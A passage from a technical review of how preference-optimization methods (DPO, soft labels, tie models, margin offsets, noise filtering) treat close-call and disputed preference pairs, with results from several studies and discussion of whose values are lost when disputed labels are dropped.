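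Remedies for displacement also did worse than plain DPO in their tests. Models trained with three modified losses had win rates between 4.0% and 8.5%, against 16.8% for DPO, and filtering out the pairs most likely to cause displacement gave at most 13.9%. Poor tuning could explain some of these failures. A simpler explanation for the harm is that labels on pairs with nearly equal scores are often arbitrary, and a model can memorize them.

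### Combining the two kinds of gap

Huang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. They argue that a useful pair has a large gap according to an outside reward model but a small one according to the model in training, which has not yet learned the difference. They call the score *alignment potential*:

alignment potential = |outside gap| − |model gap|.

The vertical bars remove the signs, so a strong contradiction counts as a large model gap and lowers the score. The fourth row of the table uses the numbers from the paper's mislabelled example, in which the model was right. The last row is hypothetical and applies the same numbers to the home-address pair, with a model that has learned only to give users what they ask for.

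| Pair | Outside gap | Model margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, not yet learned | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Clear, already learned | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Close call | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted, label wrong | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |
| Contradicted, label right | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

The average score in that dataset was about 1.3, so only the first of these pairs would be above average. Huang and colleagues selected the top 40%, about 24,000 pairs, and trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs by either gap alone helped less.

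This removes the apparent conflict between training on small gaps and avoiding them. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with a small outside gap work poorly for DPO, while the case for small gaps concerns the model's own margins, so both can be right. Selective DPO needn't conflict with the rule either. Gao and colleagues measured a pair's loss after training on other pairs, and a pair with a small margin at the start of training can become easy once the model has learned from similar examples.

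The disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to explain. Both sorted pairs, including UltraFeedback's, by the margins of models already trained with DPO, but they recommend opposite ends of the list. Qi and colleagues chose pairs with a separate model, and the pairs that were hard for it may not have been hard for the model they trained. But they got similar results with three different selectors. They also compared their method with Selective DPO at 10% of the data, where Selective DPO's average length-controlled win rate was 17.2%, below that of random selection. This comparison is unfair to Selective DPO, which is designed to keep about half the pairs, because a model may have little left to learn from the easiest tenth.

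Results on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset also conflict. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* ranked the pairs with ten reward models and found that training on the lowest tenth produced reward models that did worse than guessing. Qi and colleagues ranked the pairs by DPO margins instead, and a reward model trained on their lowest tenth scored 70.5% on RewardBench, almost as good as the 71.1% from the full dataset. The two selections probably contained different pairs. The ten reward models were trained on HH-RLHF, so they can identify labels that go against the rest of that dataset. Qi and colleagues used one DPO model trained on other data, which identifies those labels much less precisely. The lowest 10% can therefore have mostly backwards labels or mostly usable ones, depending on which model ranks the pairs.

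Alignment potential can't settle whether close calls should be discounted, because it discounts them by definition. A pair's score can't exceed its outside gap, so a pair that the reward model scores as nearly tied always ranks low, whether its responses are almost identical or represent two conflicting values. The rule also gives the same score to the two contradicted pairs in the table, even though one is mislabeled and the other would correct a mistake in the model being trained.

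### What a win rate can detect

Most of these studies measured success by win rate, which is a poor test of whether a model has learned fine distinctions. Suppose two models give identical answers except on 5% of prompts, where one gives the answer that 60% of people prefer and the other gives the alternative. Even if the judge votes as people would, the better model wins only 50.5% of the time. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, chance alone typically moves a win rate near 50% by about 1.8 points. A filter could therefore remove all such preferences without visibly changing the score.

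Accuracy on RewardBench is limited in a different way, because each comparison has one correct answer, even in the harder categories that test subtle differences. A reward model can score well while being nearly certain about every pair on which people split 55 to 45, or while getting the balance between candour and kindness wrong.

Models supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, Skywork and the datasets that Huang and colleagues used. A small gap in these datasets means that the rater gave two responses similar scores, but people might still agree strongly about which is better. Qi and colleagues tested two datasets of human choices, SHP and Anthropic's. On both, training on a tenth of the pairs with small or negative margins came within a point of the overall accuracy from training on the full dataset. This is evidence against treating all such pairs as worthless, but a model also produced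 those margins.

A test of close calls would need several human votes on each pair to identify where people split. MultiPref has four human labels per comparison, which would be enough for a small test. A developer could train one model without the pairs that split annotators evenly, and another without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, so that both had the same amount of data. New annotators could then vote on unseen trade-offs, and the developer could check which model better predicted how their votes split.

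## Ways to keep close calls: ties, soft labels and margins

A developer who distrusts the label on a close call can keep the pair and relabel it, for example as a tie, a 60:40 split or a slight preference. The model can learn things from some of these labels that it would not learn if the developer dropped the pair. But several methods that use them still give close calls less weight.

### Ignoring a tie and learning from one

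In the earlier example of the novice writer's manuscript, response A leads by 2 in candour, response B leads by 2 in kindness, and people split evenly because they give both qualities a weight of 1. A model that has learned a weight of 1.5 for candour and 0.5 for kindness would give A a margin of 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, and so predict that 88% of people prefer A. Pairs in which one response leads equally in both qualities can't correct this mistake, because their margin depends only on the sum of the two weights, which is already correct at 2.

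If the developer drops the manuscript pair or gives it a weight of zero, the mistake stays. The alternative is a *soft label* p, the share of people who prefer A. With m as the model's margin in favour of A, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), with gradient weight p − σ(m).

This is conservative DPO with a separate setting for each pair instead of one error rate for the whole dataset. At p = 0.5 and m = 2, the gradient weight is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, so training lowers the weight on candour and raises the weight on kindness until the margin reaches zero.

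The next table compares several ways to treat a tied pair, including three methods explained below. A positive number pushes the margin towards A.

| Treatment of the tied pair | Push at a margin of 0 | Push at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| DPO with a label for A | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| DPO with a label for B | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| 50% label | 0 | −0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper tie | 0 | −0.67 |
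| Davidson tie | 0 | −0.23 |
| Geometric averaging with a 50% label | 0 | 0 |

A 50% label has the same effect as one vote for each response, since −0.38 is the average of 0.12 and −0.88. With this label, the result also doesn't depend on which vote the dataset happens to contain. Every margin in DPO starts at zero, where a 50% label has no effect, so the label has no effect until training on other pairs has moved the margin.

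When two near-identical responses tie, with leads of 0.1 and −0.1, the push on each weight is about 300 times smaller than for the manuscript. Keeping such pairs with a 50% label wastes some computing time but does no harm.

### Ties as a third outcome

A soft label still treats every judgement as a win for one response or the other. Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO as a third outcome, using two statistical models of paired comparisons.

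Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold α. This gives

P(A wins) = σ(m − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−m − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. With the setting that Chen and colleagues chose, it simplifies to

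P(A wins) = σ(m/2)², P(B wins) = σ(−m/2)², P(tie) = 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2).

If the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models are both set so that two equally good responses tie half the time, then at a margin of 2 the chance of a tie falls to 25% under Rao–Kupper and 39% under Davidson. With this setting, the Davidson model gives the same probabilities as two judges voting independently, each with half the margin, with a split vote counted as a tie.

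Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model both preserve a slight preference if the dataset also includes the votes of people who did choose. Suppose 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves a 60:40 split, a margin of 0.41. Davidson's model gives 0.40, Rao–Kupper gives 0.27, and counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 0.20.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the tied pairs.

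Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version marked as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. This supports the common practice of leaving such pairs out of DPO. Adding the same pairs did no damage when training used either tie model. The best results with the tie models were about as good as those of DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point.

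The clearest benefit was in how the trained models judged new translation pairs. The table gives results for β = 0.1. The last two columns show how often each model's margins correctly identified clear pairs and ties. The last row uses Davidson's formula, and the others use Rao–Kupper's.

| Training | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
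|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% | 72% |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 | 80% | 68% |

The model trained without ties predicted a winner with near certainty in most tied pairs, sometimes favoring one response and sometimes the other. A developer who drops close calls to avoid training on arbitrary labels may therefore get a model with arbitrary and very strong preferences on close calls.

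These ties came from a program's scores, though, and people can prefer one of two responses with equal scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated responses one at a time and also compared them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training towards a margin of zero on such pairs would remove that preference.

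### Soft labels and geometric averaging

A 50% label is a soft label, and the same loss works for any other split. With a 55% label, training moves the margin to 0.2 and stops there, so the model can't memorize the pair by pushing the margin to an extreme.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels differently. It replaces the probability of each response in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. With p as the share who prefer the more popular response and m as the margin in its favour, this comes to

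loss = −log σ((2p − 1)m), with gradient weight (2p − 1)σ(−(2p − 1)m).

The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.1 for a 55:45 pair and 0 for a tie. At a margin of zero, the weights equal those of the ordinary soft-label loss, but they diverge as the margin grows.

| Soft label | Both losses, margin of 0 | Soft-label loss, margin of 2 | Geometric averaging, margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
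| 55% | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

At a margin of 2, the model overrates a response that 55% of people prefer. The soft-label loss corrects this, while geometric averaging pushes the margin slightly higher. Geometric averaging has no target margin for a 55:45 pair, and with enough training it would make the model certain, as plain DPO would. It discounts close calls according to how evenly the rater split, so it doesn't discount contradicted labels when the rater is confident.

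In the experiments geometric averaging wrote better answers. PaLM 2-L, a large language model from Google, supplied the soft labels for training a smaller model and later judged the results. These are the trained model's win rates against GPT-4's answers:

| Prompts | DPO | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday planning | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
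| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |

On the planning data, however, the soft-label model was the best of the three at predicting which response the rater would prefer. Plain DPO predicted 94% of the choices correctly on pairs like those in its training data, but only 62% when one response came from GPT-4.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the contrast to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. In its toy problem with 100 possible actions, the soft-label loss recovers the preferences accurately, but the final model's most likely action has a low reward because that action was common in the starting data. The cause seems to be that the rewards have too little weight relative to the starting data. If the same accurate rewards had more weight, the high-reward actions would become the most likely.

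A smaller β might have helped the soft-label language models in the same way, since their loss keeps margins small. In the published comparison of β values for DPO and geometric averaging, DPO did best at the lowest value tried, 0.1, so a smaller β might improve even DPO's result. The models were also tested by always choosing their most likely next word, which favours methods that exaggerate preferences.

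If the labels came from three human votes per pair instead of PaLM's probabilities, geometric averaging would give too much weight to ties. A pair on which people are evenly split would be labelled 67% three times out of four and 100% the rest of the time, so on average it would get half the weight of a unanimous pair. The ordinary soft-label loss is less affected, because training on the share of three votes is equivalent to training on each vote separately.

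### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators can also report how much better one response is. The simplest way to use this is to add an *offset* Δ to the loss, often called a margin term, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ), with gradient weight σ(Δ − m).

Another way is to multiply the ordinary loss by a strength s, which gives a gradient weight of sσ(−m). In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, both Δ and s are 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". At a margin of zero, the offset loss gives a slight preference a weight of 0.73 and a strong one 0.95. The scaled loss gives them 0.5 and 1.5, and keeps this one-to-three ratio at any given margin. Neither loss sets an upper limit on the margin, so the predicted probability can still approach certainty for a response that people only slightly prefer.

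*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the three losses using 70-billion-parameter models and the same 7,118 human-labelled pairs.

| Loss | Reward model: RewardBench | Reward model: Chat-Hard | DPO: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 52.8 |
| With an offset | 91.5 | 78.5 | 52.6 |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss produced the better reward model, especially on Chat-Hard, the category with the subtlest differences. For DPO, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The researchers chose which version of each reward model to report partly by its RewardBench score, so a lead of 1.2 points is modest evidence. If the lead is real, it suggests that giving slight preferences less weight can help a model judge subtle differences. The paper suggests this may be because annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight.

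Offsets did a little better in a smaller test. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade the strength of preferences in HH-RLHF. Training with these grades as offsets raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also propose a version that needs no grades, in which any pair with a below-average margin gets the batch's average margin as its offset. This handles close calls poorly because it gives them more weight. If the average is 1, a true tie with a margin of zero gets a weight of 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.5, so its arbitrary label does more damage.

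### Asking which preference is stronger

People use rating scales inconsistently, and two annotators who agree on the better response may still disagree about how much better it is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking a simpler question. Given two pairs, each with a preferred response, which preference is stronger? The model's current margin on the weaker pair then becomes the offset for the stronger one:

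loss = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak).

Training treats m_weak as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. The method also limits m_weak to a set range and computes it from a slowly changing copy of the model, which keeps training stable.

Each comparison trains the model only on the pair with the stronger preference, so the choice of comparisons affects how much close calls count. The random version draws twice as many comparisons as there are pairs, so each pair appears in four on average. A pair whose preference is stronger than 90% of the others trains the model 3.6 times on average, and one stronger than only 10% trains it 0.4 times. The balanced version compares each pair with two weaker ones, so close calls train the model about as often as clear pairs.

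They tested both versions with a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, using differences between the dataset's AI-assigned scores to decide which preference was stronger. They calculated win rates using UltraRM, a reward model trained on the same dataset.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
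| Offset from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled by the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Comparing preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Comparing preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The balanced version was much better at predicting labels, mainly on pairs with small score differences, but worse than the random version at writing answers. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfits to noisy weak preferences. But when they replaced the strength judgements with coin tosses, the balanced version's accuracy rose slightly, so the extra accuracy doesn't come from knowing which preferences are stronger. They attribute it to how the balanced version samples pairs, but ordinary DPO also trains on every pair equally often, so equal sampling alone can't explain it.

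The scaled loss beat the offset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where reward models were trained on human strength ratings. Here, with DPO and AI scores, the offset gave a higher win rate, so neither method is better in general.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which of two preferences was stronger, using 5,000 pairs. It agreed with the order of the score differences 75.4% of the time. The random version had a win rate of 62.2% against DPO, compared with 56.9% for offsets taken from the scores. The researchers discarded the 7.9% of comparisons that GPT-4.1 called ties. No people took part, so we don't yet know whether annotators find the question easier than a rating scale.

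### How developers handle close pairs

Early projects kept ties. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human comparisons of short video clips. They gave ties a 50% label and left out pairs that people couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is much like a lapse rate. OpenAI also gave ties a 50% label when training WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions by searching the web.

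Developers of later language models moved towards clear pairs. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 reward models used offsets based on rated preference strength, and were far more accurate on pairs with strong preferences than on pairs with weak ones. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the offset helped most when the two responses were easy to separate. Llama 3's developers discarded similar responses, and Qwen2's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which produces few close calls.

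Nvidia excludes close calls in its HelpSteer datasets from reward-model training at a later stage, after annotators have judged them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judge each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers average the three most similar judgements and round to the nearest whole number. They exclude the 22% of pairs that come out at zero because they consider those preferences too uncertain.

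This rule removes more than ties. If two annotators find the first response slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair is removed, despite the two-to-one vote. The paper tests a different filter, which removes pairs with widely spread judgements. Adding those pairs back lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. The paper doesn't test adding back the pairs whose average rounds to zero, so their exclusion rests on the argument that they might add noise.

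In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. They publish the zero-average pairs but don't train reward models on them. Other researchers could therefore train one reward model without these pairs and another that uses the individual votes as soft labels.

One result from that dataset hints that milder judgements can still be useful. Its multilingual part contains more ratings near zero than its English parts. A reward model trained only on the multilingual part scored 80.0% on the hardest questions in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 71.1% for one trained on the English parts. In these questions, the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. The multilingual part also differs from the English parts in language, prompts and annotators, so the milder ratings may not have contributed to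 the higher score.

Some developers look for difficult pairs to label them better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, check it against labels that people have verified, and search a large pool for pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. They retrieve up to eight similar pairs for each verified pair the model gets wrong, four for each it gets right with 55% confidence, and one for each it gets right with 95% confidence. Language models then relabel the retrieved pairs, guided by examples with human labels.

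The final reward models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. This is evidence that careful labelling works, though the gain comes from the whole process, including 26 million training pairs. The search also finds pairs that are hard for the model but may be easy for people.

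*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open language models, describes the opposite approach, training reasoning models with DPO on deliberately high-contrast pairs. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the chosen responses in this data come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The idea, known as *delta learning*, is that the gap in quality between the responses matters more than how good either one is.

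*Olmo 3* reports consistent gains from its DPO stage. In the Instella-MoE project, the same data at first made the model less accurate. The developers fixed this by switching off two mechanisms that spread work across the parts of their network, so the pairs probably weren't the cause. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a gain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently poor results when several other combinations of models generated the responses.

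High-contrast pairs can teach a model to reason and write more like the larger and stronger of two models. They teach it little about how much candour people would give up for kindness, because the larger model's response counts as better however it balances them.

### What it costs to ask for more than a winner

Letting annotators call a tie gives them an easy way to avoid a difficult judgement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left the option out to stop annotators "sitting-on-the-fence" and make them look for small differences.

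Lazy ties matter more if training uses them. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 4, so 98% of people prefer A, but a fifth of annotators call it a tie to save effort. If the developer drops those ties, the remaining votes still give a margin of 4. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A's share falls to 89% and the margin to about 2. Davidson's model, with the setting used by Chen and colleagues, predicts 21% ties at a margin of 4, so its estimate would barely change. The estimate could still be wrong if more annotators called ties to save effort.

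Forcing a choice has its own drawback, since annotators with no preference need some way to pick. Under the HelpSteer2 instructions, they should prefer the shorter response when everything else is equal. A model trained on those labels would learn a preference for brevity that came from the instructions. Some annotators wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal, even though they had to choose one.

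Ratings of strength are less reliable than they look in the published datasets. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators on the raw strength ratings was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering raised it to 0.84 and then to 0.88, mostly because the filtering discarded disagreement. The researchers first kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs with a wide spread, then removed pairs whose ratings averaged zero.

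The ratings may also depend on who manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while those from another company gave more ratings near zero. The researchers suggest that the companies may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Easier prompts may well be part of the reason, because the first company also supplied the HelpSteer2 annotators, whose ratings clustered near zero. "Slightly better" may therefore mean different things in different parts of a dataset, but an offset or a scaled loss would treat it the same throughout.

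Comparing two preferences avoids the need for a shared scale but takes more reading, because the annotator has to consider two prompts and four responses to give one answer. With the same effort, the annotator could label two new pairs or add a second label to two pairs that someone else has already labeled. It is still an open question which of these teaches a model more about close calls.

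## Whose judgements are lost when disputed pairs are dropped

When people disagree about a pair because they value different things, a method that discounts the disagreement can discard one side's values along with labelling mistakes. How often that happens depends on what people disagree about and on whether the method drops the whole pair or only the less popular labels.

### What annotators disagree about

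In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a gap of 1 between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference.

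By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. The two questions about a running routine would probably not count, since few people would feel strongly about them. Agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences on both sides. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it did so without many of these disputes.

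Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
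| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

If "values" means what a model should refuse and how, they contribute to a sixth to a quarter of the disputes in MultiPref, or 6–10% of all its pairs. The low end includes only refusals on safety grounds, and the high end includes every pair with a refusal. In HelpSteer2 the share is close to zero, because its few refusals concerned what the model was able to do. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference. Length alone contributes to about two-fifths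 of the disputes in each dataset, and an unclear request to about a fifth.

These figures are rough, because chance can easily move a share of 16% by 5 points in samples this small, and because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. The list also has no category for trade-offs such as candour against kindness, so it may undercount disputes about values. Even so, most of the disputes clearly involve matters such as length and layout.

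### How reward models score disputed pairs

A reward model's scores give little sign that people disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the average gap between the scores it predicted for two responses. The gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. It was 1.22 where they diverged and rose to 1.34 where they diverged strongly.

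The researchers also tested whether small margins could identify disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one on which people agreed, the rule was to guess that the pair with the smaller margin was the disputed one. Random guessing would be right half the time. On MultiPref, the rule was right 49% of the time with margins from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model, and 40% with margins from another, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The researchers' own models, which predict a spread of opinion as well as an average, were right 58–65% of the time.

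Dropping pairs with small model margins therefore wouldn't selectively remove conflicts of values. Most of those conflicts would stay in the data, and the result would depend on how training handles the labels on each side.

On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

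### Two bad answers to a harmful request

Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to remove the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that looked most likely to have been flipped, and then read some of the removed pairs. They noticed a pattern in which the user asks for something a model should refuse, both responses often give information anyway, and the rankings are inconsistent.

Fujisawa and colleagues print two examples. In one, a user who has been asking how to spy on someone wants to know where to hide a camera or tracker in a person's belongings. The chosen response is vague and mentions the risk of being found out, while the rejected one suggests specific methods. In the other, a user wants to take cocaine at a party without looking foolish. The chosen response reassures the user and breaks off before giving any instructions, while the rejected one offers pictures or a video. They consider both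 labels flipped "from a helpfulness perspective", because the annotator rejected the more informative response.

Inconsistent rankings could come from carelessness, since an annotator who sees two bad answers may click on either. They could also come from the difficulty of the task, since two careful annotators might apply different standards. One might penalize the answer that gives a wrongdoer more help, and the other the answer that makes less sense. Difficulty fits the other evidence better. When Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel HH-RLHF pairs, the majority called both responses bad in a quarter of the pairs. In MultiPref, both responses are refusals in a fifth of the disputed pairs.

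In both printed examples, though, the annotator preferred the response that gave less help with something harmful. That is the right choice if the aim is to avoid harm, so neither explanation quite fits. As in the hypothetical case of the home address, the labels may look wrong only because the model has learned to favour the more informative answer.

Removing the flagged labels raised the win rate of every method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried, with GPT-4 as the judge. But a judge that favours compliance could also prefer a model that has become less cautious, so the gain doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. New annotators could settle this by judging separately which response in each removed pair is more helpful and which is less harmful. If the original labels mostly match the judgements about harm, the filtering has removed a consistent preference.

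### A consistent minority

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs with one label each, and no annotator ever makes a mistake. Everyone agrees on 9,000 of the pairs. The other 1,000 concern a contested subject, on which a fifth of the annotators consistently prefer the opposite response to everyone else. This minority supplies 200 labels, or 2% of the dataset, and all 200 look like labels flipped by mistake.

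Under DPO, the best fit gives the majority's response an 80% chance of winning on those prompts, a margin of 1.39. At that margin, each minority label has a gradient weight of 0.8 and each majority label 0.2, so the 200 minority labels balance the 800 majority labels. Here the extra weight on contradicted labels keeps the minority's share at 20%.

The next table shows what other treatments would do, if training could fit these prompts freely.

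| Treatment | Majority and minority labels left | Predicted support for the majority's response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all labels | 800 and 200 | 80% |
| Copas's model, 2% flips assumed | 800 and 200 | 81% |
| Copas's model, 20% flips assumed | 800 and 200 | 100% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 800 and 200 | 100% |
| Drop the 200 most contradicted labels | 800 and 0 | 100% |
| Reverse those 200 labels | 1,000 and 0 | 100% |
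| Drop all 1,000 disputed pairs | 0 and 0 | Depends on other prompts |
| Keep only the contradicted labels | 0 and 200 | 0% |

Assuming that a few labels are wrong at random does little damage. With a flip rate of 2%, Copas's model assumes about 20 wrong labels among the 1,000 and treats the rest of the dissent as real. A filter that removes the most contradicted labels discards all 200 dissenting labels.

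Even when every label is kept, training can almost eliminate the minority's answer from what the model writes. If a fifth of people disagree with the majority, the learned rewards for the two answers differ by 1.39. With β at 0.1, that margin multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the majority's answer by about a million, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer would almost never give the minority's. Discounting the pair also removes the disagreement from the learned rewards, where a developer could otherwise make use of it. At β = 1, for example, the same margin would lead the same starting model to give the minority's answer a fifth of the time.

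Dropping all 1,000 pairs at least treats both sides alike. Zhang and colleagues, who regard most disagreement as legitimate, suggest removing disputed pairs or handling them separately so that a model doesn't learn only one viewpoint. But the model's answers on the subject then depend on what it learned elsewhere, which may favour one side anyway.

A developer could spot a group like this by checking which subjects the flagged labels are on. If the 2% were random errors, about 20 of them would be on the contested subject, instead of 200. But the same concentration could lead FA-DPO to reverse the labels.

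### Training on the contradicted labels

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) do the opposite of filtering out noise. They wanted reward models that reflect the preferences of people in a particular country, so they took PRISM labels from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico. They scored each pair with a "global" reward model trained on general preference data. Their method, SCPO, then proceeds in two steps.

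1. Discard a label if the global model already agrees with it, because it teaches nothing distinctive about the country.
2. Give each remaining label less weight the more strongly the global model contradicts it. At the default setting, the weight is e^m, where m is the global model's margin, with a maximum of 1. A near-tie keeps almost its full weight, while a label with a margin of −1 gets 0.37 and one with a margin of −4 gets 0.02.

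The table shows the accuracy of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the test labels that differ from the global model's predictions.

| Training data | All test labels | Contradicted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Step 1 only: contradicted labels | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Step 2 only: all labels, with strong contradictions discounted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
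| Both steps | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both steps, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on contradicted labels made the model less accurate than guessing overall, because it learned to contradict the global model even where people agree with it. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 39.1%. The full method, which uses both steps, reached 61.4% with Tülu 3, slightly less than training on everything, so the case for it is weak there.

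The third row is the most relevant to whether discounting loses distinctive judgements. Discounting strong contradictions lowered overall accuracy by only 1 point, but lowered accuracy on the contradicted labels by 9 points. Accuracy on the remaining labels must have risen from roughly 87% to 92%, which offset most of the loss. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice that the model had moved towards the global consensus.

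Only part of that loss is a loss of values. The global model contradicted about 41% of these labels, but much of that must be ordinary disagreement or error, because Skywork's reward model also contradicts 35% of the labels in MultiPref, which is unrelated to these countries. Oh and colleagues also warn that the contradicted labels don't define a country's authentic values and that a high score on them can indicate bias.

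Some of these labels correct the global model instead. In one of the paper's examples, a Canadian asks whether they are too old to start learning Japanese. The preferred response encourages them. The rejected one begins "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the model were another student. The global model scores the rejected response 6.25 higher, so step 2 nearly removes the Canadian's label by giving it a weight of 0.002. The label is right, even though it has little to do with Canadian culture.

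Oh and colleagues got their best results when they also kept some near-ties, which were labels that the global model favoured with up to 70% probability. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.7%, while training on a random selection of the same size gave 60.3%. Part of the rise could come from having more data, and they seem to have compared thresholds on the test labels. Still, their most successful version discounts strong contradictions and keeps near-ties, as several of the noise-robust losses do.

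### Values that are rare to begin with

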